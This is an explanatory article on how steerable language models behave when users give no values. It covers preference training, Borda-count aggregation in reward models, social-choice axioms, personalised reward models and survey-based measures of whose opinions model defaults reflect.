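# Default behavior of steerable language models when users give no value specification

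## Steerable models and the case where no values are given

Developers train a large language model, a program that generates text, on a very large body of writing, and then train it further so that its answers suit its users. On many questions, those users disagree about what a good answer is. One response is to build a steerable model, which answers from whatever values, group or persona someone supplies at the time of use. The steering input is the material that supplies them, such as a written instruction or a user profile. The model's default is what it does when no steering input settles how it should answer.

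The question "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" divides people in the United States largely by party. SAN's *‘Good’ or ‘Bad’*, a commentary from a news outlet, describes Republicans arguing for lower taxes on the very wealthy and Democrats for additional tax brackets. A steerable model can take either side. If told to answer as someone who puts reducing inequality first, it might write, "Yes. The largest fortunes have grown faster than wages, and a higher top rate would pay for services that most families rely on." If told to answer as someone who puts economic freedom first, it might write, "No. People have a claim to what they earn, and higher rates discourage the investment that creates jobs." (Both answers are invented.) Each is a good answer to its instruction, but the model also has to respond when a person asks the question without one.

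### How preference training handles disagreement

The standard way to fit a model to its users is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show people, called annotators, two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. From many such comparisons they train a second model, the reward model, which gives each response a number for its quality. In the widely used Bradley-Terry form, the rewards r_A and r_B of two responses fix the probability that a person prefers A to B:

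P(A > B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal rewards mean an even split, and a gap of 2 means that about 88 people in 100 would pick A. The developers then adjust the language model towards high-reward responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training*, give the solution to this problem: the adjusted model produces a response y to a prompt x in proportion to

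π_base(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y))

where π_base is the starting model and a larger β means a weaker penalty. The exponential matters when opinion is close. Suppose that 55 annotators in 100 prefer a "yes" to the tax question, and that the starting model answers "yes" half the time. A reward model that fits this split exactly puts "yes" ahead by 0.2. With β at 1, the adjusted model answers "yes" 55% of the time; with β at 10, it does so 88% of the time.

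Annotators often disagree about which response is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual judgments behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, each with 10,000 or more pairs of responses and at least three annotators per pair. Not counting pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements by hand and found that the most common cause was length. For example, annotators split between a 356-word and a 53-word answer to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Some prompts were ambiguous, and the two responses interpreted them differently. Others raised safety questions, such as a request for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically, where one response rejected the idea and the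 other offered methods. Errors in the responses played a part in a minority of cases. Few of these disagreements are about political values, so the figures are weak evidence of how annotators would divide over taxes, but they are evidence against the usual assumption that disagreement is noise.

Developers nevertheless commonly settle the disagreement during training by taking a majority vote among the annotators and training on the winner, so a three-to-one vote produces the same label as a unanimous one. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models built this way score the two responses about as far apart when annotators split as when they agree. Training on every annotator's label instead did not fix this. A language model trained with such a reward model learns to give one side's answer confidently. It also learns to give that answer to everyone, because a pooled reward model scores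 a response without regard to who is asking.

The alternative is to keep the disagreement and let the user choose a viewpoint later.

### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) provide the terms for that alternative in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. They object that RLHF fits models to an "average" preference and discards the variation around it, and they define three ways a model could preserve that variation.

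**Overton pluralism** is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The window W(x) for a question x is the set of all reasonable answers, and an Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole set, possibly within a single response. On the tax question, it would present the case for an increase, the case against, and positions in between, such as closing exemptions before changing the rates.

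**Steerable pluralism** concerns a set A of attributes, which can be values, schools of thought, or groups of people. A model M is steerably pluralistic with respect to A if, for any question x and any attribute a in A, the response M(x, a) faithfully reflects a. The two invented tax answers above are an example.

**Distributional pluralism** requires the model to be as likely to give each response as a population G is. If 60% of a country's adults favour the tax increase, the model argues for it in about 60% of its answers and takes other positions in the rest.

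The three goals call for different tests. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, illustrates this with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. For the Overton goal, an evaluator checks whether the response covers the positions people actually support. The steerable goal needs a stated condition, such as priority for people with limited mobility, and the evaluator checks whether the response follows it. For the distributional goal, the evaluator compares how often the model gives each answer with how often the public does. Passing one test does not mean a model will pass another. A change of answer also does not prove faithful steering, because a model that reacts strongly to a demographic label may still be reproducing a stereotype of the group.

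An Overton or distributional model can answer a question that comes with no stated values, but only because someone has already decided which answers fall within the Overton window or which population the model should match. That decision is hard to make for a general assistant, and Sorensen and colleagues leave open who the target population would be for a product like ChatGPT. Steerability is attractive because it postpones the choice until a particular person with particular views is present. It also serves people who do not share a fixed model's values. Developers must still decide which attributes to allow (Sorensen and colleagues give hate speech as an example of one to exclude), and an attribute as broad as nationality can hide differences among the people it is supposed to represent.

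### An empty input and a silent one

A steerable model can be written as a function M(x, s), where x is a question and s is the steering input that specifies which values to answer from. The problem is the case where s is empty, because the model still returns an answer, M(x, ∅). The definition of steerable pluralism covers only the attributes in A, which do not include an empty input, so there is no perspective for this answer to reflect.

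Several people and mechanisms can supply s:

- The developer of an application can write a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the conversation starts.
- The user can state a view or ask for one in the message itself.
- The user can save standing instructions that apply to every conversation.
- The product can keep a memory of earlier conversations and pass parts of it to the model.

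Researchers have also tried other sources for s. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) lists demographic information alongside conversation history and memory, and its own method infers a persona from a user's past choices between pairs of responses. When two sources conflict, the specifications that AI companies publish for their models rank them by authority. A model may not follow s even when it is supplied. According to *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026), a system prompt that describes a persona should be enough in principle, but post-training pushes models towards one generic, accommodating assistant, and they often behave that way even when a user wants something else.

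An input can contain plenty of text and still not specify the value at stake. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that recommends a recipe with animal products by default and should switch once it learns that the user is vegan. With that fact in the assistant's memory, s is specified for recipes but not for taxes, unless the model guesses the user's politics from their diet. A system prompt that asks only for formal English and short paragraphs specifies neither. Whether s is effectively empty therefore depends on the question as well as the input. Dierking and colleagues measure default behavior in the strict case, with a neutrally worded prompt, no stated perspective and no earlier conversation. An input with only irrelevant text raises the same difficulty for someone asking about taxes, but a test with a blank prompt may not reproduce that case exactly, since irrelevant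 text can still shift an answer.

It also matters whether the company has specified values, since it may have specified many even when the user has specified none. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) mentions system prompts, including Anthropic's, that instruct a model to avoid subjective political questions. Under such a prompt, a user who asks about taxes without expressing a preference still gets an answer shaped by the company's preference.

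### Research tasks that supply a target

Work on steerable models mostly doesn't cover this case, because its tasks specify which perspective the model should reflect. In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) give the model a scenario, a list of candidate responses, and a perspective or demographic group. The model must pick the response that best reflects that perspective instead of "a fixed, default perspective". One example, close to the tax question, is a survey item on whether the government should provide more, less, or about the same assistance to people in need. The item is labeled "Liberal", and the expected answer is "more". It would have no expected answer without the label.

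The target can be numerical. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a list of numbers between 0 and 1 for attributes such as care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A language model scores each candidate response on the same attributes, and the system selects the response whose scores are closest to the target. Without a target, the system cannot compute these distances, so a developer who wanted to run it anyway would have to supply a profile. An obvious candidate is the average profile of the population, which the method was meant to replace.

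In *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026), the input is a list of values, each paired with the strength at which the response should express it. A response succeeds if the measured strength of every listed value is close to the requested strength. If the list is empty, any response meets that condition.

Evaluations of steerability follow its definitions. In the Stanford lecture *Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen (2025) said that a test of steerability needs steering information and an answer that is correct given that information. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) scores a steered response by whether it reflects the requested value, and uses the unmodified model as a baseline for measuring the gain from steering. Wu and Bodhwani sorted the papers that met their survey's criteria by the people whose judgments define success. Among these papers, they counted seven uses of the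 steerable goal with countries or regions, nine with subgroups, and none with a population as a whole. This gap is partly definitional, since steering requires a target. Still, researchers who evaluate models this way can report excellent steering without examining what the same models do unsteered. *What Is Lost in Post-Training* is an exception. It measures both steerability and default behaviour, and treats them as separate properties because a model can favour one view by default and remain fully steerable to others.

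### Users who never choose

The paper treats a narrow default as an acceptable fallback, so long as the model abandons it once the user's views become clear. This is reasonable for users who make their views known, but those who never do will only get the default. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, trace some of the default's values to the annotators, whose judgments stand in for "human preferences" in training, and to the managers and clients who decide which values take priority. *Whose Alignment* (2026), which compares models across organizations' decisions, warns that training on aggregated preferences may build in a consensus value system.

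Fisher and colleagues argue that a model that takes no position until someone asks for one is still taking a position, because a moderate view is one view among others and staying out of a dispute tends to favour the side that is already stronger. They allow that neutrality comes in degrees and that some forms of it may be achievable for people who accept the underlying values, such as tolerance, so their claim that neutrality is "impossible" is weaker than it sounds. This section needs only the weaker point that different ways of avoiding taking sides treat the user differently. A developer can have the model refuse, change the subject, describe several views, or give an opinion and label it as one.

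Models have differed in how they respond to users who specify no values. The same researchers put 150 political opinion questions, each phrased 20 ways, to several models from 2024 and early 2025 without specifying a viewpoint. GPT-4o described a range of views in 99.3% of its responses, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21% of its responses without labeling them as one-sided. GPT-4o also classified the responses, and a small human check found 75% agreement, so the percentages are approximate.

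Steerability therefore postpones the choice of values but does not remove it. If most people keep the default settings, most people get M(x, ∅), the model's answer when no values are specified. How the model behaves in that case depends on its training, and is a separate question from how it should behave.

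## How training fills in a missing value specification

A steerable model has a default behavior whether or not anyone designs one. The reward model ranks the possible answers to every question, including questions on which the annotators disagreed. Unless a steering input directs it otherwise, the language model tends to give the answers that the reward model ranks highest.

### Pooled comparisons as a vote

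Developers fit the Bradley-Terry formula by choosing the rewards that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable. The formula has no term for the person choosing. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes an annotator's politics, income and the instructions they were given.

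They prove that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count. In a Borda election each voter ranks the options, and an option earns one point for every option below it on every ballot. For a set A of possible responses, the paper defines the count as an average:

BC(a) = (1/|A|) · Σ_b p(a, b)

Here p(a, b) is the share of pooled choices that favour a over b. By the theorem, r(a) > r(b) exactly when BC(a) > BC(b). This assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a reward function that can give any response any score, and a small penalty on large rewards that ensures a single solution. Real training data are finite and rarely uniform, so the theorem suggests how a real reward model will behave but does not guarantee it.

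The result comes from the way the fitting works. Leaving the small penalty aside, the best-fitting rewards satisfy this equation for every response a, with the sums running over all the other responses:

Σ_b 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))) = Σ_b p(a, b)

The left side is the number of wins the reward model predicts for a, and the right side is the number of wins in the data. The fitted model therefore matches each response's total wins, even if it gets individual pairs wrong, and a response with more total wins gets a higher reward.

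Suppose annotators see three answers to the tax question: "yes", "no", and an answer that explains both sides. Of every 100 annotators, 55 rank "yes" first, "both sides" second and "no" last. The other 45 rank "both sides" first, "no" second and "yes" last.

| Answer | Points from the 55 | Points from the 45 | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| "Both sides" | 55 | 90 | 145 |
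| "No" | 0 | 45 | 45 |

"Yes" would win a two-way vote against either of the other answers by 55 to 45, but "both sides" has the highest Borda score. Solving the equation above for these people gives rewards of about 0 for "no", 0.99 for "yes" and 1.52 for "both sides". Those rewards imply that 37% of people prefer "yes" to "both sides" and 73% prefer "yes" to "no", when the true share is 55% in both cases. The two errors cancel, so the shares for "yes" still add up to the correct total.

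A user who gets the balanced answer might assume that the company told the model to stay neutral on taxes. In this example nobody did, and the answer won the vote count even though most voters would have chosen a different one in a direct contest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general point that the loss function used in training, as well as deliberate safety tuning, can produce models that feel like "the safe average".

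However, Borda count does not always favour the balanced answer. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Red, the only colour that nobody ranks last, wins with 7 points to blue's 6, although three of the five people put blue first.

The winner also depends on which answers the annotators compare. If the flat "no" never appears in the tax example, only two answers remain and "yes" wins by 55 to 45. If "no" stays and the annotators also see a clumsier version of "yes", which everyone ranks just below the original, "yes" scores 210 and "both sides" 190. All 100 people give "yes" an extra point for ranking above the clumsier version, while only 45 give "both sides" an extra point. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists this sensitivity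 to near copies, or clones, among the known faults of the rule. It matters for language models because annotators usually compare responses written by a language model, which produces clones if it often phrases one position in several ways.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also exploit the rule. If the 55 supporters of "yes" all pretended to like "both sides" least, the scores would be 110 for "yes", 100 for "no" and 90 for "both sides".

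### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison records which response someone prefers, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The information is a small nuisance to them, but it may determine whether low-income students can afford college. If the developer could measure the benefit to each student and take the average, the chatbot would mention the grant, but training on pooled comparisons teaches it to leave the grant out.

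The two methods sometimes agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled comparisons rank responses by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. They also prove that no method using only comparisons can always recover the average. Borda count tends to give less weight to extreme likes and dislikes than averaging does, which hurts the low-income students here but could protect everyone else from a small group with extreme preferences.

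To test pooling on real data, the researchers used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both together. They tested all three on prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, each paired with a safe response and a harmful one. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher on 52.4% of the prompts, the harmlessness model on 3.7%, and the pooled model on 25.1%, a balance between the two aims that nobody had chosen. The hidden context in this test was an instruction to annotators rather than their politics, so the test is good evidence for the mechanism but little evidence of how a pool of annotators would settle a question about taxes.

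As a remedy, the same paper proposes reward models that estimate a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. The developer can then explicitly choose to rank responses by the low end of the range. With one version of this method, the rate on the harmful prompts fell to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Ranking by the low end is also a decision about values, because on a contested question it would favour answers that few people strongly dislike.

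### How a small lead becomes a near-certain answer

The reward model ranks the answers, and the next stage of training determines how often the language model gives each one. The earlier formula for the result of that stage multiplies the reward by β. Many papers divide by β instead, so that a larger β means a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. The calculations here also divide by β, so a β of 0.1 corresponds to 10 in the earlier formula.

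A starting model might give each of two answers to a question half the time. If 60% of annotators prefer the first answer, a reward model that fits their preferences exactly scores it higher than the second by ln(60/40), or about 0.405. Dividing by a β of 0.1 gives 4.05, and e^4.05 is about 58, so the trained model is about 58 times as likely to give the first answer as the second. It gives the first answer about 98% of the time and the second, which 40% of annotators preferred, about 2% of the time.

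| Annotators preferring the first answer | Frequency at β = 1 | Frequency at β = 0.1 | Frequency at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

When the penalty weight β is 1 and there are two possible answers, the model gives each answer as often as the annotators chose it, so its default is distributional for that pool of annotators. With a lower β, the same data produce something close to a majority default. A developer who changes β to improve the model's writing or safety also changes this default, probably without seeing this as a political decision.

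The starting model also affects the default. If it gave the second answer 58 times as often as the first, this would cancel the effect of the 60/40 preference at a β of 0.1, and the trained model would give the two answers equally often. The default therefore reflects both the text the model first learned from and the preferences of the people who compared its responses.

The three-way tax example combines both effects. The reward for "both sides" is 0.53 higher than for "yes". If the starting model is equally likely to give each answer and β is 0.1, the trained model answers "both sides" about 99.5% of the time, even though a majority of the pool prefers "yes" to "both sides".

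These calculations describe an idealised case. Actual training only approximates the formula, and a reward model scores answers to most questions by generalising from votes on other questions. Their direction agrees with the research that Kim and colleagues cite, which suggests that training against a single reward model tends to make outputs less varied.

### Objections from social choice theory

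Social choice theory is the study of how groups combine individual preferences, and one of its methods is to ask whether a voting rule satisfies basic requirements, called axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models:

- Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers response a to response b, a ranks above b.
- Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, the output is that ranking.

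In the tax example, the ranking that agrees with every majority is "yes", then "both sides", then "no". Borda count puts "both sides" first and so breaks the second axiom, though it always satisfies the first.

Ge and colleagues show that the first axiom can also fail when the reward model cannot give arbitrary scores. They study linear reward models, which score a response by a weighted sum of its features. A large reward model has this form when developers train only its last layer. For such models, fitting by Bradley-Terry or any of a wide family of similar methods violates both axioms in some cases, even when every pair of responses receives the same number of comparisons. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof but say that a correction restores the result.

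A reward model can give a lower score to a response that everyone prefers. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains this with an example that needs only one annotator. In a concrete version, the annotator cares a great deal about politeness and a little about detail. Response a is much more detailed than b or c, which are nearly identical, except that c is slightly more polite and slightly less detailed. The annotator prefers a to both, and c to b. Two of the three comparisons involve a large difference in detail, so if the weights have a fixed overall size, the best fit puts almost all the weight on detail. The reward model then ranks b above c, although the annotator prefers c. With several annotators, disagreement limits the weights without an imposed cap, because large weights increase the loss on every pair where people disagree.

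How much this matters for a default depends partly on the number of raters. Hollender and Kraiczy note that unanimous agreement on a comparison becomes less likely as that number grows. They consider the axiom more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that each judge the responses. A company that trains on judgments from thousands of annotators would seldom see them agree unanimously on a contested question.

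The majority axiom imposes no requirement when majorities form a cycle, in which one majority prefers a to b, another b to c, and a third c to a, because no ranking can agree with all three. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a result by other researchers that the probability of such a cycle approaches one as the pool of annotators grows. That cannot hold for every population, because the tax example has no cycle however many people are added in the same proportions.

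Xiao and colleagues (2025) reply more directly. The same paper summarises their result that RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency if a single person labels each comparison. Datasets such as MultiPref and HelpSteer2 do not meet this condition because they have three or more annotators per pair. Using only one label per pair, however, does not record how divided people were.

Making reward models more flexible does not remove the problem by itself. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both axioms, Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, can still fail for rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree. Pareto optimality can also fail for simple neural networks of any fixed width of at least two, if their parameters have suitable limits. They also show that changing the data can help more. If the comparisons cover all directions of difference between responses evenly, and the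 differences are equally large, linear reward models recover Pareto optimality under some further assumptions, though pairwise majority consistency can still fail. It is unclear how closely a real dataset could approach such even coverage.

Nasipuri and colleagues take the data as they are and look for the smallest adjustments to individual responses' linear scores that satisfy both axioms. Because these adjustments exist only for responses in the training data, a deployed system can use only the linear part. On a real dataset with separate labels for each annotator, that linear part had 16.12% fewer violations than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry model, a moderate improvement.

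Other training methods use a different voting rule. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to answer in a way that no alternative beats in more than half of comparisons. In the tax example, the model would answer "yes" every time, leaving aside any penalty for moving away from the starting model. So the same annotators' opinions produce a balanced default under one method and a partisan default under another. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares the methods by distortion, a measure of how far average benefit can fall short of the best achievable in the worst case. Nash learning has the best possible guarantee on this measure. The paper reports worse results for standard preference training, with no bound on distortion when developers do not draw the comparison pairs independently from the same distribution.

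None of this makes "yes" the right default. Of every 100 people, 45 rank the majority answer last, while nobody ranks the Borda winner last. Changing the aggregation rule also doesn't change whose preferences are pooled. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that a reward model trained on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors reflects an implicit aggregation rule rather than the preferences of society.

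### An experiment on combining ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the way developers combine annotators' judgments changes what the trained model does. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. The responses came from a language model without safety filters, so many were offensive. Each participant rated five responses on a five-point scale for toxicity and four other qualities, producing 27,375 ratings of 1,761 different prompt-response pairs. About three people rated each pair, and their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases.

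The researchers used the toxicity ratings to build five training sets that differed in how they handled this disagreement. On each set, they trained seven models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 1, and the researchers compared these scores with those of the same models before DPO.

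| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use the first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous pairs | −0.039 |

Training on every annotator's rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority vote, even though the annotators and responses were the same. The models were not told whose standards to apply, so this is a difference in default behavior.

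Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The amount of data could also explain the results, because the training sets differed in size. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings in all but only 1,761 pairs, and the raters were unanimous on only about one pair in seven. The weak result for unanimous pairs may largely reflect the small size of that set. Size explains less about the other results. Averaging the ratings and taking the first person's rating should both leave one rating per pair, yet averaging did much better and nearly matched the full set. This suggests that letting a dissenting rating affect the label helps, even if the label is only an average.

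The researchers also trained models on the ratings of different groups. Training on women's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.035 more than training on men's. The choice between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote made more than twice as much difference to toxicity. When the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to two categories, the improvement shrank from 0.242 to 0.198.

These results may not carry over to political questions. Most people would welcome lower toxicity, but they disagree about which answer on taxes would be an improvement. The models were also small by current standards, most were versions from which others had removed the safety training, and all the prompts concerned gender. Two human experts checked only 50 of GPT-4o-mini's judgments and agreed with 85% of them.

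### Personalised reward models and new users

A developer can avoid pooling by training a reward model that scores the same answer differently for different users, based on their earlier choices. A new user has made no choices yet, so how the model scores answers for them depends on how the developer built it.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) presents a method that represents each user by a list of numbers, z, estimated from the user's past comparisons. The reward r(x, y, z) depends on the question x, the answer y and the user's z. Before the user has made any comparisons, the system has only a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of z, typically a bell curve centred on zero. The developer can compute one reward with z set to the mean of the prior, or average the reward over all possible values of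 z.

Optimizing for the mean of the prior can produce a different default from averaging the reward over the prior. Suppose a user asks whether taxes should be higher. Let z be positive for people who want higher taxes and negative for people who do not, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The reward is 2z for "yes", −2z for "no", and 0.5 − z² for "both sides", so people with stronger views find the balanced answer less satisfying. At the mean, z is 0, so "both sides" wins with 0.5 against 0 for each of the others. Averaging over the prior also counts people with views on either side of the mean. Since z² averages 1, "both sides" falls to −0.5, while "yes" and "no" still score 0. The two methods are guaranteed to agree only when the reward is linear in z.

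A developer could also draw z at random for each new user. Some new users would then get "yes" and others "no", which is closer to a distributional answer, but each would receive the default of a randomly chosen stranger.

**Mixtures of user types.** Another design sorts people into a few types and learns a separate reward function for each. The only information available about a new user is how common each type was in training. Suppose 55% of users are of a type that scores "yes" at 2, "both sides" at 1 and "no" at 0, and the other 45% are of a type that scores "both sides" at 2, "no" at 1 and "yes" at 0. The weighted average is 1.10 for "yes", 1.45 for "both sides" and 0.45 for "no". These are the earlier Borda scores divided by 100, so the new user gets the pooled result, "both sides". If the developer assigns new users to the most common type instead, they get "yes".

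The shares come from the annotators, who may be quite different from the app's users. In this example, the weighted average switches to "yes" once the first type makes up more than two-thirds of the annotators, whatever the users' views. But the default is easy to override. If a new user chooses "yes" over "both sides" once, the probability that they belong to the first type rises from 55% to about 88%, and "yes" becomes the top answer for them.

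**Low-rank user weights.** In a third design, all users share a small set of reward components, and each user has a weight for each component. A developer can give a new user the annotators' average weights. Because the reward is a weighted sum, this gives the same scores as averaging the annotators' rewards, so the two calculations don't conflict as they do in variational preference learning. If the new user's weights are all zero, every answer gets the same reward, and the formula for the trained model returns the starting model unchanged. Some systems add a baseline reward that applies to everyone. With zero weights, only that baseline remains, and it is an ordinary pooled reward model if the developer trained it on pooled comparisons.

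*Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, a bachelor's thesis by Diaconescu (2026), provides a small example of the zero-weight case. Its method adjusts the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, along four directions related to toxicity, identity attacks, profanity and threats. A person's weights determine how far the adjustment goes in each direction. For people whose weights were weak or cancelled one another out, the method hardly changed the model's original responses. These people had a rating history, which a new user lacks, but the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

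## How the default compares with steered answers

The calculations so far predict a default from the training data and settings. To test a finished model, researchers give it survey questions that people have already answered. They first ask each question with no persona and compare the distribution of the model's answers with those of different groups. Then they ask again with a persona, such as "answer as a Republican", and check whether the model's answers move closer to that group's.

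### Scoring a default against a group

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for this work. Its dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's US polls, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The researchers give the model a question with lettered options and record the probability it assigns to each letter as the next piece of text.

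Most of the options form a scale, so the score uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move along the scale to turn one spread of answers into the other. For a question with N options, the alignment between a model and a group is

A = 1 − W(D_model, D_group) / (N − 1)

and the researchers average this over all questions. A score of 1 means identical spreads, and 0 means that the two sit at opposite ends of every scale. Representativeness is the score of the model with no persona, measured against the whole population or one group. Steerability is the average score after steering towards each group g in a set G:

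S = (1/|G|) · Σ_g max_c A(D_model(c, g), D_g)

Here c is the method of giving the model a persona: an earlier survey answer, a short self-description, or an instruction to pretend to belong to the group. The measure counts only the best of the three results for each group, which favors high scores.

Suppose the tax question has four options, and the population consists of two equally large groups. All the percentages in this example are invented.

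| | Raise a lot | Raise a little | Keep | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 35 | 10 | 5 |
| Group B | 10 | 25 | 40 | 25 |
| Population | 30 | 30 | 25 | 15 |
| Model, no persona | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Model steered to A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Model steered to B | 0 | 10 | 70 | 20 |

The distance is calculated from running totals, counted from the left, which are 10, 90 and 100 for the unsteered model and 30, 60 and 85 for the population. The gaps of 20, 30 and 15 points add up to 0.65 of a step. Dividing by 3 gives 0.217, so the default's representativeness is 1 − 0.217 = 0.783. The default scores 0.833 against group A and 0.733 against group B.

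Steering to B raises the score for B to 0.867. Steering to A changes the answers a great deal but leaves the score for A at 0.833, because the default was too moderate for group A and the steered model is too extreme. A model can therefore respond to the persona without its score changing. Spreading answers across the options can also raise the score. A model that chose among the four options at random would score 0.917 against this population, well above the default.

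### Two studies from 2023

Santurkar and colleagues applied these measures to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. With no persona, the models differed from US demographic groups about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Training on human feedback did not close this gap. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had such training, was less representative of the population than the older davinci, which did not. Steering brought most models closer to the groups they were imitating, but models still matched some groups better than others.

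Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model and scored it with a different measure, Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the answer options. With no persona, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The people who supplied its human feedback were mostly North American, but the amount of feedback training had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled, which surprised the researchers.

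On some questions, the model's default answers were also much more one-sided than the public's in any of these countries. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it.

Durmus and colleagues steered the model by asking how someone from a given country would respond. The answers generally moved closest to those of the country named, but they could overshoot. For example, about 31% of Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The default gave that answer a probability of 0.8%, and the model steered to Russia gave it 73.9%. The steered model gave "morally acceptable", which 42.1% of Russians chose, only 0.5%. Naming a nationality therefore brought in the conservative view that the default had almost left out,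 but it overstated how common that view was and almost left out the view that more Russians held.

### Newer models and the language of the prompt

Durmus and colleagues also translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, without naming a country. The answers did not move towards the opinions of people who speak those languages. Questions in Russian still produced answers closer to American than to Russian opinion.

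Later models respond differently, but Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found that their unsteered answers still matched some countries better than others. They compared eight models, the newest of which was GPT-5, with people in 66 countries and regions on 144 questions from the World Values Survey. They used the Santurkar alignment score but obtained each model's spread of answers by asking it to write down a percentage for each option. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt, and did not match China especially well. For most countries, the average answers of all the countries surveyed would have scored higher than DeepSeek-R1 did.

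The researchers then changed the prompt language, covering ten countries and eight languages. The table gives the scores for two of those countries, averaged over the eight models and for GPT-5 alone.

| Prompt | China, average | China, GPT-5 | Germany, average | Germany, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no persona | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.841 | 0.883 |
| Local language, no persona | 0.837 | 0.860 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
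| English, persona | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.861 | 0.913 |
| Local language, persona | 0.859 | 0.898 | 0.877 | 0.913 |
| English, persona and five real examples | 0.860 | 0.900 | 0.858 | 0.898 |
| Local language, persona and five real examples | 0.877 | 0.904 | 0.890 | 0.922 |

On average, asking in the local language helped about as much as naming the country in English, and doing both helped more than either alone. Using the local language raised the score in over 82% of comparisons across all ten countries. Liu and colleagues conclude that language steers more effectively than existing methods, but this does not hold for GPT-5 with China and Germany. Naming the country raised GPT-5's score for China by 0.061, compared with 0.025 for switching to Chinese. Switching to German alone slightly lowered its score for Germany.

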